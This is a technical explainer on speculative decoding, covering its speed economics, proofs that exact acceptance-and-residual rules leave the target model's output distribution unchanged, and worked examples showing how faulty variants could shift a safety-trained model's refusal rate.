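# Does speculative decoding leave a model's outputs, and its safety behaviour, unchanged?

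## What is speculative decoding, and what would count as leaving outputs unchanged?

Speculative decoding makes a large language model generate text faster. A small *draft model* proposes the next few words, and the large *target model*, whose answers the operator wants to serve, checks them all at once and keeps those that pass. Under the standard checking rule, every possible answer has exactly the same probability as it would from the target model alone, whatever the draft model is. In 2026 the technique is an ordinary part of the software that runs language models, so a far smaller model may have proposed much of the answer a user sees. That smaller model may never have been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the precise meaning of "unchanged" matters for safety as well as quality.

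### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and generates text as *tokens*, which are short words, fragments of longer ones, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the *next-token distribution*. After "The weather today is", it might give "sunny" 40% and "cold" 25%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

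Picking the token is a separate step, which the operator can configure. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the listed probabilities. The *temperature* setting adjusts those probabilities first. A low temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, treat all these settings as plain sampling from an adjusted distribution. For greedy decoding, the adjustment raises the largest probability to 100% and sets the rest to zero.

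So "the model's distribution" is only well defined once the decoding settings are fixed. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the general point that one trained model can have different output distributions under different decoding procedures. Changing the decoding step could therefore alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

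### Why checking is cheaper than writing

To produce each token, the processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives figures that put this at 140 GB per token for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, compared with less than 1.4 GB of other data. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, takes about 24 milliseconds to read 80 GB, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Reading that much for every token caps generation at around 42 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes much less time, so the chip's computing units are mostly idle.

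When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are available from the start, so the processor can handle them together and use each weight many times once it has loaded it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the bottleneck is then arithmetic rather than memory. Speculative decoding allows similar parallel processing during generation. Once a draft model has proposed some tokens, the target model can compute its next-token distribution at each of those positions in a single pass.

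Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, examined how much time a few extra tokens would add to each part of such a pass. The large matrix multiplications are limited by the time it takes to load the weights, which are the same for one token or five. Attention, the step that looks back at earlier text, is limited by the time it takes to load a stored record of that text, which does not grow with the draft. Communication between chips has a roughly fixed delay. Their target model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and took 14.1 milliseconds per token; their draft model had 4 billion and took 1.8. Drafting four tokens and checking them should therefore take about 4 × 1.8 + 14.1 = 21.3 milliseconds, which is faster than ordinary decoding if a round yields more than about 1.5 tokens on average. They measured 5.73 milliseconds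 per token on a programming benchmark and 7.52 on news summaries, speedups of 2.46 and 1.92 times.

Contrary to a common misconception, speculative decoding increases the total amount of arithmetic, because the work on every rejected token is wasted. Barrow (2026), in *Why is Speculative Decoding Fast?*, explains that the speedup comes from using capacity that would otherwise sit idle. When a server processes many users' requests together, there may be little idle capacity. Kozyrakis (2026), in *Cadence*, looked at a single step with 112 requests in the serving program SGLang. SGLang's default speculative decoding raised total throughput by 13%, but 26% of the requests ran slower than they would have without it.

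The design of the target model also affects the speedup. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Finn (2026), in *The economics of speculative decoding*, points out that when few requests are being processed at once, each extra draft token tends to need sub-networks that the chip has not yet loaded, so even a rejected token adds memory traffic. All of these factors limit speed without affecting which words the model produces.

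### One round, step by step

In an example round from vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source serving program, the prompt is "The weather today is". The draft model proposes K tokens before each check. Here K is four, and the candidates are "sunny", "and", "warm" and "outside". The target model then reads the prompt and all four candidates in one pass and produces five distributions, one for each candidate's position and one for the position after the last.

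The software now goes through the candidates from left to right. "Sunny" and "and" pass. At the third position the target model's choice is "clear", so the software replaces "warm" with "clear". It also discards "outside", because the target model had scored that word as a continuation of "sunny and warm", which is no longer the text. The round produced three tokens, two from the draft model and one from the target model, and the next round starts from "The weather today is sunny and clear".

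If all four candidates had been accepted, the fifth distribution would have supplied one more token without another target pass. A round therefore yields between 1 and K + 1 tokens. Even with a useless draft model, the target model needs no more passes than in ordinary decoding, although the time spent drafting is lost. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, a 97-million-parameter target model with a 6-million-parameter draft model produced a 38-token sentence in nine target passes.

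At temperature zero, a candidate token passes if it is the target model's most probable token at that position. With sampling, many tokens are permissible, each with its own probability, so the rule has to compare the draft and target models' probabilities and accept or reject the candidate partly at random.

### Origins and present use

The draft-and-check loop first appeared in a greedy form. Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, trained extra output layers on a translation model to predict several tokens ahead, then kept the longest run of predictions that greedy decoding would also have produced. Leviathan and colleagues, at Google, extended the idea to sampling in November 2022. They took the name from speculative execution, the practice by which a processor carries out a task while it is still finding out whether it needs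 the result. Chen and colleagues, at DeepMind, arrived at the same method independently and published it in February 2023. (Their notation can trip up a reader who compares the two papers. Leviathan and colleagues write p for the target model's probabilities and q for the draft model's, which is the more convenient convention; Chen and colleagues have the letters the other way round.)

By 2026, speculative decoding was common in the main serving programs, including vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's TGI (Kadadekar, 2026, *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*). Marques, Flynn and colleagues (2026), who work on such software at Red Hat, call the technique a core optimisation in *Parallel All the Way Down*. Developers now often train a small network to serve as the draft model for one particular target model.

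### Three meanings of "unchanged"

People who call speculative decoding "lossless" can mean any of three things.

The most demanding standard is *equal distributions*, which means that for every prompt, the accelerated system gives each possible answer the same probability as the target model alone would at the same settings. This is what "exact" means in the technical literature. At temperatures above zero, the target model alone will usually produce different texts on two runs, so a difference between one run with a draft model and one without it doesn't show that the distributions differ.

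*Equal greedy text* is a narrower requirement. It means that at temperature zero, the same prompt yields the same tokens with or without the draft model. Anyone can test this by comparing the two outputs. *Equal scores* means only that the accelerated system does as well on some benchmark, within noise. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* lists a separate test for each of the two stricter senses. One checks that samples converge on the target distribution, and the other checks that greedy outputs match.

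Equal distributions imply both of the others. Greedy decoding is sampling from a distribution with all its weight on one token, so a system that reproduces the target model's distribution at every setting also reproduces its greedy text. (On real hardware, rounding errors can make the text differ.) Likewise, any score computed from the outputs alone has the same average, whether it counts working programs or refusals. Individual measurements will still vary by chance. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Chen and colleagues recorded 45.1% for Chinchilla alone and 47.0% with a draft model. They drew 16,400 samples at 100 per problem, so there were 164 problems, and the two percentages correspond to 74 and 77 of them. A gap of three problems could plausibly arise between two runs of the same system.

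The reverse implications do not hold. For example, suppose a rule keeps a draft token if it is the target model's most probable token, and otherwise draws a fresh one from the target model's distribution. At temperature zero, this rule always gives the same output as the target model, so tests on greedy text would not detect a fault. But suppose that at temperature 1 the most probable token has a probability of 60% under the target model and 50% under the draft model. The draft model proposes it half the time, and the rule keeps it. In the other half, the fresh draw picks it 60% of the time. The token therefore appears 80% of the time instead of 60%.

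Equal scores guarantee even less, because a system could lose thirty correct answers and gain thirty others without changing its total. Similarly, two systems that each decline 90 of 100 harmful requests may not decline the same 90.

Any claim that outputs are unchanged must also specify which model they are compared with, as the 2018 experiments by Stern and colleagues show. When they froze the translation model's original weights and trained the extra layers on ordinary data, they never got above 1.76 accepted tokens per step. When they let training alter those weights too, and used text generated by another model as training data, the figure reached 4.95, but the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by 0.81 points. The check in this faster version still reproduced greedy decoding exactly, but it was greedy decoding of the altered model, not the original.

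For a deployed chatbot, "unchanged" means unchanged from the target model as deployed, safety training included. Stern and colleagues, like some later writers, call the model that does the checking the "base model", but elsewhere in the field that term means a model that has only learned to predict text, before its developers train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Speculative decoding does not restore the model's behaviour from before its safety training, because the weights that do the checking are whichever ones the operator has loaded as the target. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how training built safety mitigations into the weights of a model for personal devices, and those same weights check the proposals of its draft model. An operator who loads a target model without safety training gets that model's behaviour, however safe the draft model would have been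 on its own.

### The safety worry

A draft model may be an older or smaller model with weaker safety training, or none, and an attacker might have trained it to prefer harmful answers. Kadadekar asks whether such a model can make unsafe behaviour pass the acceptance step. The opening of an answer is the obvious place to check, because the target model continues from whatever text comes before, and a few words of agreement at the start can influence the rest of the answer.

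Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and suppose for simplicity that the first token settles whether the answer refuses or complies. At temperature 1, the target model alone would comply 5% of the time, and the draft model, which has no training to refuse, would comply 90% of the time. If the acceptance rule is exact, the final answers comply 5% of the time, even though most of the draft model's proposals are compliant. If the rule instead kept every draft token to which the target model gave at least a 1% chance, the answers would comply 90% of the time, even though the target model's weights had not changed.

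## Why does accepting or resampling draft tokens reproduce the target model's distribution?

For each drafted token x, the exact rule compares the target model's probability p(x) with the draft model's probability q(x), both given the same preceding text. The software keeps x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It therefore always keeps x when p(x) is at least as large as q(x), and keeps it one time in four when q(x) is four times p(x).

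After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the *residual distribution*, which gives each token a probability proportional to max(0, p − q), where p is the token's probability under the target model and q is its probability under the draft model. Tokens with a higher probability under the draft model than under the target model therefore have zero probability in the residual distribution. Only these tokens can be rejected, so the replacement is never the rejected token.

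Both p and q are the probabilities after temperature and any other decoding settings are applied. If the settings rule a token out, its p is zero, so the software neither accepts it from the draft model nor draws it as a replacement. The rule also needs complete distributions from both models over a shared vocabulary. *Lossless but Not Free* (Chordiya, 2026) gives the example of TinyLlama, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and so cannot draft for Llama 3.1, which has 128,256.

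### The proof for one token

The draft model proposes some tokens more often than the target model would, and others less often. The acceptance test rejects some of the overproposed tokens, and resampling replaces them with underproposed ones. The proof consists of checking that these two corrections together give each token the probability it has under the target model.

Any token y can reach the output in two ways. Either the draft model proposes y and the software keeps it, or the software rejects the draft model's proposal and draws y as the replacement.

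The probability that the draft model proposes y and the software keeps it is

q(y) × min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y)).

If q(y) is zero, the ratio is undefined, but the draft model never proposes y and both sides are zero. *On the SPOT*, a paper that applies the same rule to models that fill in text out of order, treats this case explicitly.

The replacement route requires the overall probability of a rejection. Adding up min(p, q) over all tokens gives the probability that the software keeps the draft, which is the *acceptance rate*. The rejection probability is 1 minus that sum. Since the target model's probabilities add up to 1, the 1 can be written as the sum of p over all tokens:

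1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ [p − min(p, q)] = Σ max(0, p − q).

The software also divides max(0, p − q) by the last sum, the residual's normaliser, so that the replacement probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the rejection probability by the probability of drawing y as the replacement therefore cancels the two sums and leaves max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

The total probability that the output is y is therefore

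min(p(y), q(y)) + max(0, p(y) − q(y)) = p(y).

If the draft model gave y a higher probability than the target model did, the left side is p(y) + 0. If it gave y a lower probability, the left side is q(y) + (p(y) − q(y)). Both equal p(y), so the result does not depend on q.

The cancellation works because p and q both add up to 1. If the draft model gives some tokens more probability than the target model does, it must give others less by the same total amount. Rejection removes the excess, and resampling moves it to the tokens that had too little. Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. both prove the result in essentially this way.

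If p and q are identical, the residual is zero divided by zero, but it is never used because no token can be rejected. Chordiya's code falls back to p in this case as a precaution. Chordiya also tested the rule in 50,000 simulated trials on made-up distributions over 30 tokens. Goodness-of-fit tests detected no difference between the output and p for four kinds of distribution, including a nearly identical pair and a badly mismatched one.

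### The rule applied to a harmful request

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the first token of the answer can only be one of three. The target model gives "Sorry" by far the highest probability, while the draft model, which has no safety training, gives "Sure" the highest.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, p | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Draft model, q | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
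| Chance of passing if drafted | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | |
| Drafted and kept, min(p, q) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Added as a replacement, max(0, p − q) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Output | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1 |

In 1,000 such requests, the draft model proposes "Sure" about 800 times and "Sorry" and "The" about 100 times each. The software keeps all 100 drafts of "Sorry", 40 of the 800 drafts of "Sure" and 60 of the 100 drafts of "The". It therefore accepts 200 drafts, an acceptance rate of 0.20. "Sorry" is the only token to which the draft model gives a lower probability than the target model does, so the residual contains only "Sorry", and that token replaces all 800 rejected drafts. The final counts are 900 for "Sorry", 40 for "Sure" and 60 for "The", the same as without a draft model.

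"Sure" makes up 20% of the 200 accepted drafts, five times its share under the target model. The combined output matches the target model's distribution only because the replacement tokens exactly offset such differences.

### Why the replacement must come from the residual

Drawing the replacement for a rejected token from p, the target model's full distribution, breaks the guarantee. In the example, the software would still keep 100 "Sorry", 40 "Sure" and 60 "The" drafts, but the 800 replacements would split into 720 "Sorry", 32 "Sure" and 48 "The". The output probabilities would become (0.82, 0.072, 0.108). Compliant openings would nearly double, from 4% to 7.2%, even though every replacement came from the safety-trained model.

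The accepted drafts already include "Sure" as often as the target model would produce it, so any "Sure" added by resampling is surplus. This faulty rule gives token y a probability of min(p(y), q(y)) plus the rejection probability times p(y). That sum can never exceed 2p(y), so the error at most doubles a token's probability at one position, but the factors can multiply over several positions. A simulation like Chordiya's would quickly reveal the error: in 50,000 trials, "Sure" would appear about 3,600 times instead of 2,000, with chance variation of around 44.

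Sampling from p can produce the right replacement if the software adds a filter, which plain resampling from p leaves out. *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the software draws a candidate y from the target distribution, keeps it with probability 1 − min(1, q(y)/p(y)), and otherwise draws again. In the three-token example, the filter keeps "Sorry" eight times in nine and never keeps the other two tokens, so the result is again always "Sorry".

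The filter is unnecessary for language models, because the vocabulary is finite and the software can compute the residual directly. De Bortoli and colleagues worked with models that generate images and robot movements from continuous values, whose options can't all be listed. The filter is a poor solution there because, averaged over accepted and rejected drafts, it needs one sample from the target distribution per step, as many as sampling from the target without a draft. The researchers used a different replacement method that is also exact.

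### How the rule differs from ordinary rejection sampling

*Rejection sampling*, an older statistical method that looks similar, turns samples from one distribution, q, into samples from another, p. It first finds M, the largest value of p(x)/q(x) over all tokens x. It then draws a token x from q and accepts it with probability p(x)/(M × q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a new token from q and repeats the test.

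Under this test, the probability of drawing and accepting any particular token is p(x)/M, so the accepted tokens follow the target model's distribution with no correction needed. But this test is stricter. In the refusal example, M is 9, because the target model gives "Sorry" nine times the probability that the draft model does. "Sorry" always passes, but "The" passes only one time in 15 and "Sure" one time in 180. Overall, one draft token in nine (11%) is accepted, compared with 20% under the speculative rule.

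In an appendix, Leviathan and colleagues consider a version that makes only one attempt with the strict test and, if the token is rejected, samples from the unmodified p. This is exact, since accepted tokens and replacements both follow p. Resampling from p is wrong after the lenient test, and the faulty rule in the previous section combines these two steps.

The difference in acceptance can be much larger than in this example, because M depends only on the token whose probability the draft model underestimates by the largest factor. Suppose the two models agree almost perfectly, except that the target model gives one rare token a probability of 1% and the draft model gives it 0.01%. M is then at least 100, so ordinary rejection sampling keeps at most 1% of drafts. The speculative rule loses only about one percentage point of acceptance to that token. If the draft model gives the token zero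 probability, M is infinite and rejection sampling fails, but the speculative rule can still produce the token through the residual.

A still simpler exact method is to draw a token from p, independently of the draft, and then check whether it matches the draft token. The output is always the target model's own draw, so no proof is needed. But the draft token is accepted only when the two happen to match, which in the example has probability 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.06, or 12.8%.

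| Method | Drafts kept | Replacement after a rejection | Output for "Sorry", "Sure", "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative rule | 20% | Drawn from the residual | 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 |
| Same test, plain resampling | 20% | Drawn from p | 0.82, 0.072, 0.108 |
| Rejection sampling, one attempt | 11.1% | Drawn from p | 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 |
| Draw from p and compare | 12.8% | The draw from p | 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 |

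No exact method can keep more than 20% of single drafts in this example. The draft and the output can both be y with probability at most min(p(y), q(y)), because the draft is y with probability q(y) and the output must be y with probability p(y). The speculative rule reaches this limit for every token at once. De Bortoli and colleagues note that probability theorists already knew this construction as a *maximal coupling*, a way of drawing from two distributions together so that the results agree as often as possible. The rejection probability equals the total variation distance between p and q (half the sum of their absolute differences), which is 0.80 in the example. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves the same optimality for its own setting.

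### Temperature zero and fixed drafts

At temperature zero, the target distribution gives one token, a, a probability of 1. If the draft model proposes a, the ratio p(a)/q(a) is at least 1, so the software keeps it. If the draft model proposes anything else, the ratio is zero and the software rejects it. The residual is then positive only at a, so the replacement is a.

At temperature zero, the general rule thus reduces to the greedy check described earlier, which accepts only the target model's top choice. This holds even if the draft model samples at a higher temperature. On the harmful request, if the target model gave "Sorry" a probability of 51% and "Sure" 49%, the output would still be "Sorry" every time, however often the draft model proposed "Sure", just as in greedy decoding without a draft. Chordiya's code handles this case separately, without random numbers, and on simple stand-in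 models it reproduced the greedy sequences exactly with one, two, four and eight tokens per draft.

In the opposite case, the draft proposal is fixed and the target model samples. Some systems have no draft model and instead copy what followed the last few words when they appeared earlier in the prompt or answer. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats such a copied token d as a draft with q(d) = 1. The acceptance probability is then p(d), and the residual is the target distribution with d removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1.

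If the copied token is "Sure", for instance, the software keeps it 4% of the time. Otherwise it draws "Sorry" with probability 0.90/0.96 and "The" with probability 0.06/0.96. The overall probabilities are again 0.90 for "Sorry", 0.04 for "Sure" and 0.06 for "The". The widely used programs Transformers and llama-cpp-python get the same result by drawing a token from p and checking whether it matches the draft token. This method accepts a fixed draft token just as often, because the chance of a match is also p(d).

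### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so it is enough to show that each next token follows the target model's distribution given the text so far. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove this by induction in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, adding a sequence argument to Chen and colleagues' single-token proof.

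The single-token proof covers the first token. Now suppose the first n tokens have the target model's joint distribution, and let h be any text of n tokens. If the next position has a draft token to check, the software keeps or replaces it, and the single-token proof applies with p and q computed after h. The next token is therefore y with probability p(y | h), the target model's probability for y after h. Multiplying this by the probability of h gives the target model's probability for h followed by y. Repeating this step extends the result to the end of the answer.

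Yin and colleagues simplify their proof by assuming that the draft model writes to the end of the answer in every round. Real systems draft K tokens at a time and produce an extra token when all K are accepted, so the proof must also cover that token. Chordiya extends the induction to this case, noting that the extra token follows p(y | h) because the system samples it directly from the target model's distribution.

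The target model computes its distributions before the software accepts or rejects any draft tokens, so it computes the one for the fourth position as if the first three draft tokens were already part of the text. The software uses that distribution only if it has accepted all three, in which case they are part of the text.

In the refusal example, suppose K is 2 and the target model would write a comma after "Sorry" with probability 0.95. With probability 0.10, the draft model proposes "Sorry" and the system accepts it, then checks the second draft token in the same round. With probability 0.80, "Sorry" replaces a rejected "Sure" or "The". The second draft token was a continuation of the rejected token, so the software discards it and starts a new round after "Sorry". In both cases, the next token is a comma with probability 0.95. The total probability of "Sorry" and a comma is therefore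 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.855, which equals the target model's own probability, 0.90 × 0.95.

Discarding the draft tokens after a rejected one introduces no bias because they had no influence on the rejection. The software accepts or rejects each token using only p, q and a random number at that position. If it rejected a token because of the text that followed, it would be selecting among continuations, and the unmodified proof would no longer apply.

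A verification rule can look ahead and remain exact, but its acceptance probabilities and residual have to change. Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* with a language of two tokens, A and B. At every position, the target model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, while the draft model gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. With two tokens per draft, the standard rule keeps an average of 10/9 draft tokens per round.

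Their method checks the two tokens together. It always keeps AB and BB. It keeps AA a quarter of the time and otherwise replaces both tokens with a single B. For BA, it always keeps the B and replaces the A with B half the time. The average number of accepted draft tokens rises to 11/9. The first token is still A with the right probability, 1/3, because AB contributes 2/9 and the quarter of AA that is kept contributes 1/9.

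This improvement is compatible with a theorem by Yin and colleagues that no exact rule has fewer expected rejections than the standard one. The theorem covers only rules that accept or reject each token based on that token and the text before it, which Sun and colleagues' rule does not do. In experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, block verification ran 5% to 8% faster than the standard rule.

Sun and colleagues also give a test for whether any such checking procedure is exact. After one round, the target model alone continues the text until there are K + 1 tokens, including those from the round. The procedure is exact if and only if these tokens always have the same joint distribution as K + 1 tokens generated by the target model alone. The number of tokens a round produces can therefore depend on the draft, as long as this condition holds.

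### What the proof assumes

The proof holds however good or bad the draft model is, provided the software follows the procedure. Ding and colleagues set out the conditions in a detailed proof for fixed drafts, which also covers when an answer stops. The target distribution at each position must be computed from the text that actually precedes it. Before each token, the software must check whether to stop, as in ordinary decoding, and it must discard anything it evaluated beyond the stopping point.

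The acceptance test must also use the probabilities from which the draft token was actually sampled. Suppose the draft model in the refusal example always proposes its most likely token, "Sure", but the software still uses q = 0.80 in the test. It would accept "Sure" 5% of the time and replace it with "Sorry" 95% of the time, so "The" would never appear. With the correct value, q = 1, the output would match the target model's distribution exactly.

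The acceptance test also needs its own random number, drawn separately from the one that chose the draft token. Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1 and uses it for both steps. It drafts "Sorry" if the number is below 0.10, "Sure" if it is between 0.10 and 0.90, and "The" if it is higher. It then accepts "Sure" only if the same number is below 0.05, and "The" only if it is below 0.60. Neither can happen, so the software rejects both every time and always outputs "Sorry". The system would refuse more often than the target model, even though its acceptance and replacement formulas are correct.

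## What does the choice of draft model change?

Under an exact rule, the draft model affects the speed of generation but not the probability of any particular text. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) ran one target model, Vicuna-13B, with seven drafting methods at temperature zero on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Method | Source of the drafts | Tokens per target pass | Speedup | Correct answers |
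|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLD | Text copied from the prompt | 1.75 | 1.53 | 26.8% |
| SpS | Separate model, 68 million parameters | 2.38 | 1.54 | 26.5% |
| Medusa | Extra output layers on the target model | 2.65 | 2.02 | 26.5% |
| Hydra | Extra layers that also read earlier draft tokens | 3.74 | 2.50 | 26.5% |
| EAGLE | Small network that reads the target model's internal states | 4.03 | 2.62 | 26.8% |
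| EAGLE-2 | As EAGLE, with branching drafts | 4.97 | 3.06 | 26.5% |
| EAGLE-3 | As EAGLE-2, reading several of the target model's layers | 5.93 | 3.44 | 26.5% |

The fastest method's speedup was more than twice that of the slowest, while the scores differed by about four problems. Even equal scores wouldn't prove that the methods produced the same text, but the theorem predicts this pattern.

### How many tokens a round yields

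The acceptance rate at a position is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q. Leviathan and colleagues convert this rate into an expected number of tokens per round by assuming that every draft token has the same probability α of being accepted, independently of the others.

Each round yields one token from the target model in any case, either as a replacement or as the extra token at the end. The first draft token adds another with probability α. The second counts only if the first also passed, so it adds one with probability α², and so on up to α^K. The expected total is

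1 + α + α² + … + α^K = (1 − α^(K+1))/(1 − α).

With K = 4, a round yields about 3.36 tokens at α = 0.8 and 1.25 at α = 0.2.

Drafting takes time too. If one draft step takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, a round takes as long as Kc + 1 target passes, and the speedup is the expected number of tokens per round divided by Kc + 1. (This assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one.) Chen and colleagues' timings, 1.8 milliseconds for the draft model and 14.1 for the target model, give c = 0.13. With K = 4, the speedup is then 2.2 at α = 0.8, but at α = 0.2 it is 0.83, which is slower than using no draft. Shortening the draft to K = 1 makes the speedup (1 + α)/(1 + c), which is 1.06 at α = 0.2. Leviathan and colleagues prove that some draft length gives a speedup whenever α is greater than c.

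The acceptance rate α varies from token to token. In the earlier three-token example, it is only 0.20 for the first token of the answer, because the draft model's most likely token is "Sure". Once "Sorry" is in the text, the draft model may predict the rest of the sentence quite well. A draft model that differs from the target model on whether to refuse therefore slows generation at the tokens where their predictions differ. With Chen and colleagues' timings, a round that rejects its first draft token takes 21.3 milliseconds to produce one token, compared with 14.1 without a draft model, a difference that a user would not notice.

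Late draft tokens are rarely accepted, because every earlier token in the round must be accepted first. vLLM (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 runs with seven draft tokens per round, the first is accepted more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%. A constant α of 0.7 would give much the same result, since 0.7⁷ is about 8%. On a busy server, checking the last token takes computing time from other users' requests.

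Some systems therefore vary the number of draft tokens they check. vLLM Ascend's *Speculative Decoding Guide*, written for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives an example configuration that drafts three tokens when the server is handling up to 64 requests, one token for 65 to 128 requests, and none above that. The number of requests doesn't depend on which tokens the draft model has just proposed, so this cannot bias the output. A drafting method called DSpark also estimates each draft token's chance of passing the check. vLLM then checks the tokens with the highest chances across all the requests it is serving, up to a limit that depends on the load.

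Choosing by confidence preserves the distribution only if the decision to check a position does not depend on the token drafted there. Suppose that in the refusal example the software skipped the check whenever the draft was "Sure", and drew a token from p instead. The output probabilities would change from 0.90 to 0.86 for "Sorry", from 0.04 to 0.032 for "Sure", and from 0.06 to 0.108 for "The". This happens because the software discards some drafts based on which token was drafted, and the ordinary test does not correct for that. A confidence score computed only from the preceding text avoids the problem.

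### Checking by exact match

The simplest exact rule draws a token from p and keeps the draft token only if the two match, without comparing any probabilities. After a match, the software moves on to the next draft token in the same round. Otherwise, it discards the rest of the draft. In both cases the output is a draw from p, regardless of whether the draft token came from a model, a table or a fixed guess.

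The chance of a match is the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all tokens. A product of two probabilities can't be larger than the smaller of them, so this sum never exceeds the standard rule's acceptance rate. In the refusal example, the chance of a match is 0.128, while the standard rule's acceptance rate is 0.20.

The gap between the two rules can be much wider when the models agree. If the draft model had exactly the target model's distribution in that example (0.90, 0.04 and 0.06), the standard rule would keep every draft, while exact matching would keep 81.5%. If ten continuations were equally likely under both models, exact matching would keep only 10%. Exact matching is therefore least efficient for open-ended text at high temperatures, and at temperature zero it keeps as many drafts as the standard rule.

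In return, exact matching doesn't require the software to store q. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 32 bits per probability, the standard rule has to store about 2 megabytes for each request with four draft tokens. Exact matching also prevents errors caused by wrongly recorded draft probabilities, because it doesn't use them.

vLLM Ascend uses the p/q test by default, and a separate setting determines whether the draft model samples its tokens or always proposes the most likely one. If it always proposes the most likely token, the draft is fixed, so exact matching would accept it as often as the p/q test does. AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* describes a system whose draft model always proposes its most likely token, whatever temperature the user sets for the target model.

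Decoding can be faster or slower when the draft model always proposes its most likely token instead of sampling. Suppose the target model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the draft model gives them 0.80 and 0.20. Sampled drafts pass the standard test 85% of the time, but the first token passes 95% of the time if the draft model always proposes it. In the refusal example, always proposing the most likely token is slower, because that token is "Sure", which passes only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for sampled drafts.

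### Where the drafts come from

In the original design, the draft model is a separate small model. It receives the same text as the target model and generates its guesses one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues usually got the best results from a draft model about a hundredth of the target model's size, because a larger one would match the target's output more often but take longer. Developers may have trained the draft model separately from the target model, so its refusal behaviour may differ.

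The draft does not have to come from a neural network. Leviathan and colleagues tried a table that guesses each token from the one before it, for English-to-German translation. The acceptance rate was about 0.2, and with three guesses per round the table still made an 11-billion-parameter model 1.25 times as fast. Copying from earlier text takes as little compute, and suits tasks such as editing a program, where much of the output repeats the prompt. These methods may not supply probabilities, and vLLM's sampling code allows for drafts without them.

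In most of the newer designs, the draft component uses the target model's internal computations. In *multi-token prediction*, the target model has a built-in component that predicts further ahead. According to vLLM's description, this component makes its first guess from the latest token and the target model's internal representation of the text, then feeds its own result back in to make the next. Google's Gemma 4 models use a variant in which the component is a separate download but still reads the target model's internal states.

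EAGLE-3 is a small separate network trained for one target model. It takes as input the internal states of several of the target's layers, and it also drafts one token at a time. P-EAGLE, a variant that Marques and colleagues describe, predicts all the draft positions in a single step.

DFlash, a *block-diffusion* drafter, also fills a whole block of blank positions at once. It places information from the target model directly in the memory that the drafter's attention layers read from. Drafting in parallel is fast, but tokens that are each plausible alone may not fit together. DFlash's successor, DFlash2, lists several candidates for each position and looks for a sequence that scores well as a whole. DSpark adds a small step that adjusts each token based on the one before it.

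The p/q test preserves the target model's distribution only if q is the probability with which the whole drafting procedure chose the token. So when DFlash2 samples its sequence, it passes the scores from the final selection to the checking step, rather than the network's first guesses.

A drafter trained to imitate the target model will probably learn many of its refusals if the training examples include requests the target refuses. A general-purpose small model may not refuse the same requests. If the acceptance rule is exact, this difference affects only how long it takes to produce a refusal.

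Drafting can also run at the same time as checking. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) put the draft model on its own chip. While the target model checks one draft, the draft model prepares a continuation for each of the most likely results. If the actual result is one of these, the next draft is ready immediately; otherwise the system falls back on another way of drafting. Either way, the target model checks the new draft as usual, so the output distribution stays the same. Their system was on average 30% faster than the strongest speculative decoding systems they compared it with. Part of the method changes how the draft model samples, which makes the results of checks easier to predict but lowers the acceptance rate. This change to q doesn't alter the output distribution, because the checking step uses the changed probabilities.

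### Several candidates for the same position

If the target model rejects the first draft token, it may still accept a second candidate for the same position. *LOOPSPEC* (Cho, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *looped* models, which pass the text through the same small stack of layers many times. The target model is in effect its own draft model. An early pass supplies the first candidate, a later pass supplies the second, and the final pass gives the target distribution. In one such model with 32 passes, the most probable token after the first pass already matched the final one more than 86% of the time on mathematics problems.

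The system tests the first candidate in the usual way. If it fails, the replacement must follow the residual distribution, so the system tests the second candidate against the residual instead of p. If that also fails, the system subtracts the second candidate's distribution from the residual and draws from what is left.

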